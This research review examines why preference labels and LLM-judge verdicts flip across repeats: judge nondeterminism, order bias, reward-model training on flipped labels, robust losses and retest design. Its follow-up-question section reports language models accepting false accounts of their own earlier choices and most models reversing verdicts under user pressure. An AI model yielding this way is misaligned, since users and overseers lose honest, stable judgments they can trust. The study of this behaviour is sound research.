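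Language model judges can change their verdicts between runs even at a temperature of 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at this setting on Google's cloud platform. The rate of changed verdicts ranged from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. One suspected cause, which Ayyagari did not test, is rounding. The hardware may add numbers in a different order depending on what other requests it is handling, and the tiny difference that results can change a close verdict.

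The changes were concentrated on a few comparisons. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate was 4.9 percent overall but about 40 percent on the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once. This implies that only about one comparison in eight had any change of verdict.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found a similar pattern with 50 repeats per pair at a temperature of 1. The study used 29 pairs of closely matched responses and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair, a measure Yagubyan calls the flip rate. Ignoring ties, two verdicts on the same pair would differ between 14 and 24 percent of the time. But the median flip rate was only 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other. Around a third of pairs got the same verdict every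 time, while eight of the 29 had flip rates above 20 percent for each judge.

None of the human retests has close to 50 judgments per person on each pair. That many judgments let researchers estimate the choice probability for every pair instead of inferring it from an average. A constant rate of slips would have spread the changes evenly across pairs, so most of the changes must come from something about the particular pairs. Closeness may not be the only cause, because Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the responses between repeats, and some pairs may be more sensitive to order than others.

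### Swapping the two responses

A simple model shows why order matters most on close pairs. Suppose a judge gives the two responses scores v₁ and v₂, in the order they appear, and adds a bonus b to whichever comes first. It chooses the first response if

v₁ − v₂ + b > 0

With no randomness, the judge gives the same verdict every time it receives the same prompt. Swapping the order of the two responses changes the verdict whenever their scores differ by less than b. Swapping can therefore reveal near-ties that repeating the same prompt would not.

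Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, had Qwen3.5-27B compare summaries of radiology reports at a temperature of 0. The model judged each pair in both orders while playing one of six readers, such as a ward doctor who dislikes omissions or an emergency doctor who wants the urgent finding first. In one comparison of two summarising models, between 14.4 and 28.8 percent of verdicts changed with the order, depending on the reader. These figures include pairs judged a tie in only one order, so complete reversals were less common.

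The researchers then repeated the judgments about thirteen hours later. They sorted the results into four outcomes (A, B, tie and order-dependent), and the kappa between the two runs was 0.90 to 0.97. When both runs produced a clear winner, it was the same one at least 99.6 percent of the time. That percentage excludes the pairs most likely to change, but the kappa includes them and is also high. A judge can therefore be sensitive to order in almost the same way on two occasions.

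This stability depended on keeping the prompt fixed. Shen and colleagues had tailored one summarising model to the ward doctor and another to the emergency doctor. When they reworded the description of the ward doctor, the share of order-dependent verdicts between these two models rose from 49.4 to 73.4 percent. The model tailored to the ward doctor then won only 34.5 percent of the comparisons that still had a clear winner. Five similar preferences held after rewording.

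Sensitivity to order varies widely between judges. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which swapping the responses changed 25 to 50 percent of verdicts. In their own tests, swapping changed an average of 9.9 percent of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3 percent on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs in which one response is objectively correct. On JudgeBench, the rate was about 2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but 10.5 percent for GPT-5.4.

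Developers can discard the order-dependent verdicts, as Shen and colleagues did when collecting labels to personalise their models. But this probably removes many close pairs, which they could keep as ties instead.

### How a judge can be consistent and wrong

A judge that always picked the first response would repeat itself perfectly, but it would be right only half the time if the better response were equally likely to come first or second. Norman and colleagues found a milder case of this in Qwen 3 8B. The table gives their JudgeBench results for six judges.

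| Judge | Alpha across identical repeats | Verdict changes when order is swapped | Kappa with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% | 0.606 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.915 | 21.9% | 0.578 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 38.0% | 0.325 |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro were equally repeatable, but one was far more accurate. Repeating an identical prompt reveals only the errors that vary from run to run. If a judge favours one position in the pair, or overlooks the same mistake in a proof every time, asking again will produce the same wrong verdict.

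The paper also gives Qwen 3 8B a position-bias score of 0.192 on MT-Bench, which would mean that one position won about 69 percent of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that 18.9 percent of verdicts on MT-Bench changed with the order, because without ties, so large a bias would require at least 38 percent to change. The rates in the table are easier to interpret.

Combining several runs helps with errors that vary between runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier asked their three models whether summaries contradicted the original articles. The majority answer from three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate than a single run. Turning off random sampling made the models perfectly repeatable but lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, by contrast, each judge had its own bias towards harsh or lenient scores, so averaging more essay scores made the estimate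 more precise but did not correct the bias.

The more consistent judge can be the worse one. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two small models that scored each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of responses and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3 percent, but LLaMA's scores were further from human ratings.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose testing whether a judge keeps its verdict when an edit doesn't affect quality and changes it when a small edit does. Judges that were steady under irrelevant edits scored 0.945 for steadiness but only 0.319 for responding to relevant edits. The researchers also found that models reading only the surface form of the responses could reproduce 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench. A shallow rule can therefore be perfectly repeatable and still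 agree with people about as often as annotators in public RLHF datasets agree with each other.

### Asking a follow-up question

In the third kind of repeat, the prompt still contains the judge's first answer. Wu had found that human annotators rarely objected when shown a response they had rejected, and ran a related test on fifteen language models. Each model chose between two responses from HH-RLHF and explained its choice. In the next message, Wu thanked the model for preferring the response it had rejected and asked for more detail.

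Nine models accepted this false account in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33.0 percent. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 corrected 99 of 100 false accounts. In the remaining case, it had first praised response B for returning to practical steps and called A unhelpful and repetitive, but after the false account it praised A as focused and called B a confusing tangent.

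A model can correct a false account of its choice without having a stable preference, because it can read its earlier answer. Wu repeated the test with a first answer that gave only the choice, to see how much the models relied on their explanations. Acceptance of the false account rose significantly in four models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still corrected almost every false account. They could read their original choice and compare the two responses again.

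Most models gave way under explicit pressure, when the user described the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median rate of giving way was 91.4 percent across thirteen models. (Wu excluded two others because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false account of the model's choice.) The models could see what they had chosen and changed their answer when asked to, so this rate measures something quite different from the share of swaps that the human annotators left unreported, although the two figures are close.

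Models were also more likely to accept a false account when their first preference disagreed with the existing human label. Wu called these preferences weak, but a model could disagree with the label and still be certain of its choice. Swapping the responses, or sampling the first verdict many times, would have measured strength more directly.

Giving way to a follow-up also doesn't show a lasting change in preference. The follow-up doesn't alter the model, so a new conversation with the original prompt should produce the original verdict about as often as before, though Wu did not test this. A company's update to its model can cause lasting changes, and Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes make these updates without notice.

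### Comparing models with people

Qwen3-32B agreed with itself between 61 and 74 percent of the time, similar to the 68 percent for the ten chatbot users who judged response pairs again after three days. This similarity doesn't show that the model is about as unsure as a person, because the model's figure depends heavily on its temperature. At temperature 0, its self-agreement would be close to 100 percent. People's flips can come from tiredness, a misreading or something that happened between the two judgments.

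A low flip rate also can't be interpreted the same way for a language model as for a human annotator. A model judge run at temperature 0 may always choose the first response even when it has almost no preference, while an annotator who is equally torn could choose differently each time.

Judges might still help find the pairs on which people are likely to flip. If people reverse their choices mostly on close pairs, and judges change their verdicts on the same pairs, developers could use cheap repeated model judgments to decide which pairs to show annotators again. Testing this would require pairs that both people and models have judged repeatedly. Haldar and Hockenmaier note that existing benchmarks contain no repeated judgments by the same person and recommend collecting them.

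## Reward models trained on deliberately flipped labels

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs held out from training by checking how often it scores the annotator's chosen response higher. Flipped labels limit how well any model can do on this test. If annotators have settled preferences but each label is wrong with probability 0.2, a model that always ranked the two responses correctly would match only 80 percent of the held-out labels.

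Wrong test labels also make models look more alike. If a model ranks a share a of pairs correctly and labels are wrong at random with probability e, it matches this share of them:

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

When e is 0.2, a model that is right on 90 percent of pairs scores 74 percent, and one that is right on 80 percent scores 68 percent, so a 10-point difference shrinks to 6 points.

An error rate of 0.2 produces a flip rate of 32 percent, but near-indifference can produce the same flip rate with a lower ceiling on how many labels a model can match. If annotators are equally likely to choose either response on 64 percent of pairs and are sure about the rest, no model can be expected to match more than 68 percent of their labels.

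### Swapping labels in HH-RLHF

Wu measured how much wrong labels harm reward models by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Wu left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. For each version of the training set, Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and repeated the training with several random seeds.

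Accuracy on the test pairs fell by only 0.9 points with 10 percent of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20 percent and 4.5 points with 30 percent. With half the labels swapped, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance. The reward margin (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's) shrank much faster. Based on a fitted curve, the average margin halved with 16 percent of labels swapped for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one.

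Wu presents this as hidden damage, but much of it follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. *ROPO* (2024) proves that if a share η of labels is flipped at random, the best-fitting model changes its predicted probability from P to

P + (1 − 2P)η

When 16.3 percent of labels are flipped (η = 0.163), a response that should win 90 percent of the time wins about 77 percent of the time, and the reward difference falls from 2.2 to 1.2. A difference of 2.2 halves when 19 percent of labels are flipped, and a very small one halves at 25 percent. A well-fitted model's margins should therefore shrink as its labels become less reliable. The larger model kept half its margin at higher flip rates than the formula allows, so it probably wasn't fitting the label frequencies closely.

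The formula also explains why accuracy stays steady. As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped at random, the better response is still labeled as preferred more often, and accuracy falls only because the model has limited data. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models tolerated flips in 30 to 40 percent of labels. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by language models, flipping 30 percent of labels even reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.183 to 0.086.

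Wu then used best-of-N sampling to test whether the corrupted models could still pick good responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, a corrupted reward model picked the response it scored highest, and the uncorrupted reward model scored that response. The improvement over a random response was 0.335 points with no labels swapped, shrank as corruption increased, and was about zero with half the labels swapped.

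The result at 50 percent was inevitable, because those labels contain no information about which response is better. The figure for no swaps is inflated, because the uncorrupted model scored the responses it had been used to select. But the decline between those two levels is a real loss, and a developer could easily miss it because every corrupted model's own scores rose as the number of responses to choose from increased. Even random scores would rise this way, since the highest of 64 numbers tends to be higher than the highest of two.

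Ranking accuracy can also be a poor guide to the quality of a trained model's responses. Xu and colleagues trained a small language model with DPO on a variant of HH-RLHF in which the chosen responses are much better than the rejected ones. Flipping 10 percent of labels lowered its ranking accuracy only from 98.9 to 93.5 percent, but its win rate against the starting model fell from 87 to 34 percent. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40 percent of labels cut accuracy from 68 to 52 percent, but the win rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent.

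### The labels were not clean to begin with

Wu's uncorrupted labels already contained errors. If a share e₀ of them was wrong, randomly swapping a share s makes the total

e₀ + s − 2e₀s

The last term accounts for wrong labels that swapping corrects. Wu estimates that 10 to 15 percent of HH-RLHF labels are noise. If the true figure is 15 percent, the smaller model's margin halved when about 26 percent of labels were wrong, rather than 16 percent.

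*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives a far higher estimate, putting the noise in HH-RLHF at 39 percent. If those errors were all random, no model could match more than 61 percent of held-out labels, but Wu's smaller model matched about 67 percent. So at least some of the errors must be predictable, as they would be if many annotators preferred longer answers.

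### Swapping only the close pairs

Wu also swapped 30 percent of labels selectively, choosing either the pairs with the smallest margins or those with the largest. Swapping the small-margin labels made the 86-million-parameter model reverse its ranking on 40 percent of test pairs, compared with 23 percent for the large-margin labels and 20 percent for a random selection. Wu concludes that unstable preferences are especially harmful because they are concentrated on close pairs.

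However, an annotator who is torn between two responses doesn't choose the worse one every time. If the labels on close pairs were random, flipping all of them would produce another set of random labels, and on average the model would be no worse. The severe damage implies that the original labels on these pairs were informative. The pairs may have been close for the model that scored them but not for the annotators.

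The finding also conflicts with earlier work. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used reward models to estimate the preference strength of each pair. It found that the 20 percent of pairs with the lowest strength made a reward model worse, and that flipping their labels made it better. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and flipped the 25 percent of labels that differed from the model's predictions. A chatbot trained on the resulting labels improved more than one trained on the originals.

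Different measures of closeness might explain the conflict. If researchers subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, the lowest values are for pairs where the model disagrees with the label, and flipping those labels may correct errors. If they use the absolute difference, the lowest values are for pairs with nearly equal scores. Wu defines the margin in the first way, which makes the harm from flipping labels harder to explain. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

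*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) simulates labels that are closer to coin flips. The researchers set the choice probability between 0.4 and 0.6 for 10 to 80 percent of pairs, and found that the resulting reward models led to worse decisions as that share grew. They suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous pairs. But the assigned probabilities replaced the ones implied by the true rewards, so the simulation represents annotators who can't see a real difference between responses. If two responses really are equally good, evenly split labels correctly teach the model to score them equally.

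### What the Bradley-Terry formula already covers

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another is s(d), where d is the difference in reward between the two responses and s is the logistic function. If annotators are indifferent, about half the labels favour each response, and training settles at d = 0. Labels from nearly indifferent annotators therefore need no correction, provided there are enough labels on the same pair or similar pairs.

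A constant error rate does need one. It calls for the mixture that Xu and colleagues train on, but with the same e for every pair:

(1 − e)s(d) + e·s(−d)

Lapses can produce such a rate. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an annotator who sometimes labels at random and otherwise follows the ideal probability. Random labels are right half the time, so e is half the share of lapses. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the training labels with random ones, which is equivalent to flipping a quarter of them, lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3 to 75.7 percent.

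The two formulas are almost alike on close pairs but differ greatly on clear ones. The table shows this for labels that favour the response with the lower reward, with e at 0.1. The pull is how strongly such a label pushes the two rewards towards the opposite order during training.

| Reward difference | Chance of such a label, Bradley-Terry | Chance with 10% errors | Pull, Bradley-Terry | Pull with 10% errors |
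|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 12% | 20% | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 11% | 0.99 | 0.05 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a wrong click on a pair where one response is clearly better has almost the largest possible influence on training. A version of the formula that allows for labeling errors gives that click almost no weight, because a mistake is a much more likely explanation than a real preference for the worse response.

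Neither formula can account for a preference that changes over time. If an annotator chooses A with probability 0.9 in the first half of a project and 0.1 in the second, both formulas give d = 0, and no value of e below one half changes this.

### Correcting the loss for errors

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two ways of correcting for a constant error rate, and show that both also work for reward models. The ordinary training loss for a pair is L(d) = −log s(d), where d is now the reward of the recorded winner minus that of the loser. The conservative version mixes in the loss for the opposite label:

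(1 − e)L(d) + e·L(−d)

This stops the model from becoming too sure of any single label, but it pulls predictions further towards one half when the errors have already done so. The robust version subtracts the opposite loss instead:

[(1 − e)L(d) − e·L(−d)] / (1 − 2e)

To see why this works, take d as the reward difference in the direction of the true preference. A correct label, which has probability 1 − e, contributes (1 − e)L(d) − e·L(−d) before the division. A wrong one, with probability e, contributes (1 − e)L(−d) − e·L(d). In the average, the L(−d) terms cancel and leave

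[(1 − e)² − e²]L(d) = (1 − 2e)L(d)

Dividing by 1 − 2e gives the loss that clean labels would have produced.

The correction needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data as training on clean labels, where e is the error rate. This is 2.8 times as much at an error rate of 20 percent and 25 times at 40 percent. The correction also assumes that e is known, below one half and the same for every pair. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose e by trying several values on held-out data.

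The researchers tested the losses by training models to write positive film reviews, with 40 percent of the preference labels flipped. A separate sentiment model scored the reviews. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, which matched DPO on clean labels. When they trained a reward model first, the ordinary loss scored 0.78, the conservative loss 0.87 and the robust loss 0.94. The conditions favoured the robust loss, because the researchers had removed close pairs and then added exactly the kind of error it assumes.

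The correction can do harm if flips have a cause other than labeling error. Suppose annotators prefer A with probability 0.8 and therefore flip on 32 percent of repeats. A developer who attributes the flips to error would set the error rate e to 0.2. The robust loss then treats the true probability as (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1 and pushes the rewards apart without limit. Ordinary Bradley-Terry would have learned the correct reward difference of 1.4.

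Corrections that assume a constant error rate also fail when errors are concentrated on certain pairs. Xu and colleagues flipped labels according to features such as response length. When they flipped 40 percent of the labels in UltraFeedback, robust DPO ranked 47.7 percent of test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9 percent for ordinary DPO. Their own method reached 70.8 percent, but it had an advantage because it estimated each pair's error rate from response length, one of the features used to decide which labels to flip.

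Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse random flips and uncertainty. They represent uncertainty by dividing d by a constant, which moves every choice closer to even odds. They prove that a model can still rank new pairs almost perfectly under either kind of noise if the preferred and rejected examples are well separated and there is enough data, though poorly separated examples require far more.

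Robust methods can perform worse than ordinary ones when there is little noise to correct. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports one test with no added noise in which ordinary DPO had a win rate of 55.0 percent, compared with 40.0 and 35.3 percent for two robust versions.

### Whether to drop the weak labels

Developers can instead remove doubtful labels or give them less weight. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is correct and weights the label accordingly. In one example, the prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The response labelled as better gave the right number, then added a long series of unrelated and often wrong answers. The method gave this label a weight of 0.037, which seems reasonable because the response clearly broke the instructions.

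Most doubtful labels are harder to judge than deliberately flipped ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) kept about 5 million pairs whose labels agreed with both a reward model trained on human-verified data and a second automated judge. A filter like this removes misclicks, but it can also remove pairs of similar quality and preferences that differ from the models' judgments.

Experiments on dropping difficult pairs have had mixed results. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked pairs by how badly models trained on other pairs predicted their labels. Dropping the hardest half of UltraFeedback raised win rates by 9 to 16 percent over ordinary DPO. Flipping the hardest 40 percent of labels in a separate test did not help, so most of these labels were probably not errors. Larger models could also use more of the difficult pairs. The best share of the data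 to keep rose from 64 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, did the reverse and kept only the 10 percent of pairs that were most difficult for an already trained model. On a large set of human preferences, a reward model trained on this tenth scored 70.6 percent on RewardBench, compared with 70.1 percent for the full set and 68.8 percent for a random tenth. On three datasets with automated labels, it beat a random tenth but not the full set. Both papers count a pair as most difficult when a model strongly disagrees with its label, so their recommendations for similar pairs conflict. This may be partly because they used different models to measure difficulty.

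Developers can also keep close pairs but train on them differently. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used DPO on the clear pairs in UltraFeedback. On the 7,387 closest pairs, they trained the model to imitate the preferred response without pushing it away from the other one, which makes sense if both responses are good. One model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.4 percent with ordinary DPO to 14.4 percent, but its win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 20.4 to 16.6 percent. Treating half the data as close, instead of about a tenth, cut the AlpacaEval figure to 3.8 percent.

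Like OpenAI's summarization project, Kaufmann and colleagues keep weak preferences, but they train the reward model to assign smaller reward differences to weak preferences than to strong ones. They infer strength from signals such as response time, and compare times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's answers, because some people answer faster than others. In simulations, their method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry using 61 to 83 percent as much data. The simulated annotators answered faster when their preference was stronger, but a real annotator may also answer quickly out of carelessness.

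## How to tell noise, near-indifference and changing preferences apart

Few researchers have designed retests to find out why people flip. The table compares the main retests, and its last column lists explanations that the results rule out as the main cause of the flips.

| Task and study | Interval | Answers per item | Flip rate | Ruled out as main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot responses, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 3 days | 2 | At most 32% | Nothing for certain |
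| Translations, Kreutzer and colleagues | Same task | 2 | Roughly 25% | Nothing for certain |
| Repeated chatbot exchanges, Ghafouri and colleagues | Unknown, perhaps none | 2 or more | Not measured | Nothing for certain |
| Offensive texts, Abercrombie and colleagues | 2 weeks | 2 | 26% | A few careless annotators |
| Kidney patients, Keswani and colleagues | About 2 days between sessions | 6 to 10 | About 7–37%, depending on scenario | Equally common slips on all scenarios |
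| Sacrificial dilemmas, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | About a week | 3 | 14% | Lasting changes of mind after reflection |
| Gambles, Camerer | Same session | 2 | 32% | Lack of motivation |
| Gambles, Agranov and Ortoleva | Same session | 3 spaced out, 3 in a row | About 30% on hard questions, 1–2% on easy ones | Equally common slips on all questions |
| Language model judges, Yagubyan | New conversation each time | 50 | 14–24% | Equally common slips on all pairs, memory |

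Researchers learned little about why answers changed from the retests with two answers per item. They learned more when they asked each question more times or varied something else, such as the difficulty of the choice. A good retest of chatbot preferences would do both.

### Why three answers are not enough

A flip rate of 32 percent fits both an annotator with a p of 0.8 on every pair and one who is evenly torn on 64 percent of pairs and certain about the rest. Asking a third time doesn't help to tell them apart. As with Agranov and Ortoleva's students, the flip rate is two thirds of the share of pairs on which three answers vary. The share of unanimous pairs is therefore

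1 − 1.5 × flip rate

which is 52 percent for both annotators. A fourth answer does separate them.

| Four answers | p = 0.8 on every pair | 64% coin-flips, 36% certain |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 41% | 44% |
| Three to one | 44% | 32% |
| Two to two | 15% | 24% |

With about 150 pairs, each judged four times, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of telling these two cases apart. Less extreme mixtures would take more pairs.

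Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, prove more generally that when coins each have their own probability of heads, tossing every coin t times reveals only the first t moments of those probabilities (their average, the average of their squares, and so on). In most retests, A and B are arbitrary labels, so the third moment follows from the first two. A third answer therefore adds no information, but a fourth does. If A had a fixed meaning, such as the longer response, the overall share of A answers might be enough to tell the two annotators apart. That share would be 80 percent for an annotator who chose the longer response with probability 0.8 every time, but at most 68 percent for the one who was torn on 64 percent of pairs.

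Four answers per pair can show whether flips are concentrated on certain pairs. If they are, near-indifference on those pairs is a likely cause. If p is about 0.8 on every pair, the annotator may have moderate preferences or may often make mistakes.

### What the order of the answers reveals

A change in preference can also produce two As and two Bs. If the answers are independent and the probability p of answering A stays the same, each of the six possible orders has probability p²(1 − p)². The answers should therefore form two blocks, AABB or BBAA, in a third of these cases, whatever the value of p and even if p differs between pairs.

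If the order of labels is random, a third of two-to-two splits should come in blocks (AABB or BBAA). A larger share suggests that a new preference persisted. Suppose an annotator chooses their favourite with probability 0.9, but on a tenth of pairs the favourite changes halfway through. In 200 pairs, we would expect 22 or 23 two-to-two splits, with 16 of them (about 71 percent) in blocks, compared with 7 or 8 if the order were random.

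Changes at other times produce three-to-one splits, ABBB if the change comes just after the first answer and AAAB if it comes just before the last. With independent answers, the differing answer comes first or last in half of three-to-one splits, so a higher share also suggests lasting change.

Memory can also produce blocks, because someone who remembers their last answer may repeat it. Researchers can test for this by spacing the four judgments evenly and checking whether the excess of blocks shrinks as the gaps get longer. Too few blocks would suggest that people are alternating on purpose, as many of Agranov and Ortoleva's students did.

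Birnbaum (2012), in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, uses a related idea to test whether one person's answers to many questions are independent across rounds. He counts the reversals between every two rounds, then calculates how much these counts vary. If the person's true preferences changed partway through, rounds on opposite sides of the change should differ on more questions than rounds on the same side, so the counts should vary more than they would if answers were independent. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, object that the test's false alarm rate is unknown. Counting blocks avoids this problem because their expected share is exactly a third if answers are independent.

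### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can also vary the task or record more than the choice.

| | Noise | Near-indifference | Changing preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference strength | Flips even on "much better" | Flips mostly on "slightly better" | Flips at any strength |
| Tie option | Few flips become ties | Many flips become ties | Few flips become ties |
| Response time | Some answers too fast for reading | Slower answers | No clear pattern |
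| Longer retest interval | No more flips once memory has faded | No more flips once memory has faded | More flips |
| Swapped order | Flips if people click one side out of habit | Flips on close pairs if people slightly favour one side | No effect |
| Obvious-answer items | Some wrong answers | Almost no wrong answers | Almost no wrong answers |
| Incentives for care | Fewer flips | Little effect | Little effect |

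No single row is decisive. For example, people may slip more often on difficult pairs, which would look like near-indifference in the first row.

Obvious-answer items are especially useful alongside repeats. *How Humans Help LLMs* describes an annotator who pays attention with probability η and otherwise guesses. Even when attentive, the annotator wavers on a share δ of pairs, and the second answer is then random. The chance of giving the same answer twice is

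1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Repeating a pair once reveals only the product η(1 − δ). With 68 percent self-agreement, the product is 0.36. That could come from an annotator who never wavers but is attentive only 36 percent of the time, or from one who is always attentive but wavers on 64 percent of pairs.

Suppose the same annotator gets 2 percent of obvious items wrong. Guesses are wrong half the time, so the annotator guesses on 4 percent of items and η is 0.96. Then δ is about 0.62, and most of the flips come from wavering.

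This estimate may be too generous, because a lazy annotator can often spot an obviously bad response at a glance. Better items would hide the decisive flaw near the end of a long response. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* suggests using a reward model to find suitable pairs. Having an expert check ordinary labels would be less efficient. *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates that an expert would need to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator on three of four public datasets, because most preferences in them are unclear.

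Pairs of identical responses can serve as another check. Qiu and colleagues included some in their study of similarity, and in the second round annotators gave them the top similarity score in 15 of 16 judgments. In a preference task, an annotator who calls one of two identical responses "much better" probably hasn't read them.

Researchers could test incentives by offering a random half of annotators a bonus for correct answers to the obvious items. If the bonus made flips on ordinary pairs less common, carelessness must have caused some of those flips. According to *How Humans Help LLMs*, pay that rises steadily with measured quality works better than an all-or-nothing bonus once a company checks enough labels.

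None of these tests identifies constructed preferences. Detecting those also requires varying the wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend.

### Response times

The time people take to answer can be informative even without repeats. In the drift-diffusion model, close pairs take longer because the evidence favours neither response strongly and needs more time to reach a threshold, b or −b. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the average decision time as

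b × tanh(bv) / v

where v is the difference in value and tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1. When v is zero, the average is b². The choices themselves follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward difference of 2bv, so each choice probability has its own average time.

| Probability of choosing the better response | Average decision time, compared with an even pair |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
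| 0.8 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 73% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.999 | 29% |

Decision times are therefore most useful for measuring how strong a clear preference is. Hundreds of choices might not distinguish a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.999, but the average time differs by a third. Times are less useful for finding near-indifference, because an annotator with a p of 0.8 decides only 13 percent faster than one with a p of 0.5, and the standard deviation of individual times is around 80 percent of the average. Detecting that difference would take about 500 answers at each value of p.

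The model also leaves out lapses in attention. A very fast answer to two long responses suggests that the annotator didn't read them, while a very slow one could mean that the annotator was undecided or was interrupted.

Preference-learning researchers have recently begun to use response times. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) combines them with choices to decide which comparison to ask about next. Sawarni and colleagues report that this approach needs substantially less data than using choices alone. Their own method works on data that developers have already collected. They prove that for linear reward models, the error from learning on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because people almost always answer clear comparisons the same way. With response times, the error grows much more slowly.

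Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on images, which people take in quickly. They note that with text, reading time may depend on the text itself. An annotator could spend two minutes reading two long answers and three seconds choosing between them, so the recorded time would mostly measure the length of the answers.

Kaufmann and colleagues found that real response times from MultiPref did not improve their reward model. Annotators had also rated preference strength and justified their choices, which may have obscured how long they spent deciding. Measuring preference strength by agreement between annotators instead raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3 points over ordinary Bradley-Terry. Using annotators' stated preference strength raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

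Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to estimate a group's average preference when each person answers only once. If half the group chooses A and half chooses B, quick answers suggest that people hold firm but opposing views, while slow answers suggest that most are nearly indifferent. The method weights each choice by its response time, and it did better than a choice-only method on real decisions between smaller payments now and larger ones later. But it assumes that everyone has the same threshold for answering, so a group of cautious people with firm views could look undecided. Echenique and colleagues point out that standard preference datasets don't yet include response times, although recording them would cost almost nothing.

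### Intransitive triples

If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no single ranking fits all three answers. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes measuring self-consistency by counting such cycles. Annotators don't have to judge any pair twice, so the check needs no second session and memory matters less. It does need all three comparisons between three responses to the same prompt, and each must be a separate choice, because a ranking like the ones OpenAI's labelers gave for InstructGPT can't contain a cycle.

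Suppose an annotator has a fixed ranking of A over B over C and slips with probability e on each pair. A cycle occurs if the only slip is on A and C, or if the annotator slips on both other pairs but not on that one. The total probability is

(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

This is exactly half the flip rate, so a flip rate of 32 percent would produce cycles in 16 percent of triples.

Cycles are rarer still if errors depend on how close the responses are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.8 prefers A to C with probability 0.94. They would flip on 25 percent of repeats on average but produce a cycle in only 7.5 percent of triples. Labels can therefore have a low rate of cycles and still be very inconsistent on repeats.

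An annotator who compares three items in pairs and tosses a coin for each forced choice still avoids a cycle 75 percent of the time. Amidei considers the measure unsuitable for forced choices for this reason. If annotators can also declare ties, and all three answers are equally likely, random answers are consistent only 48 percent of the time.

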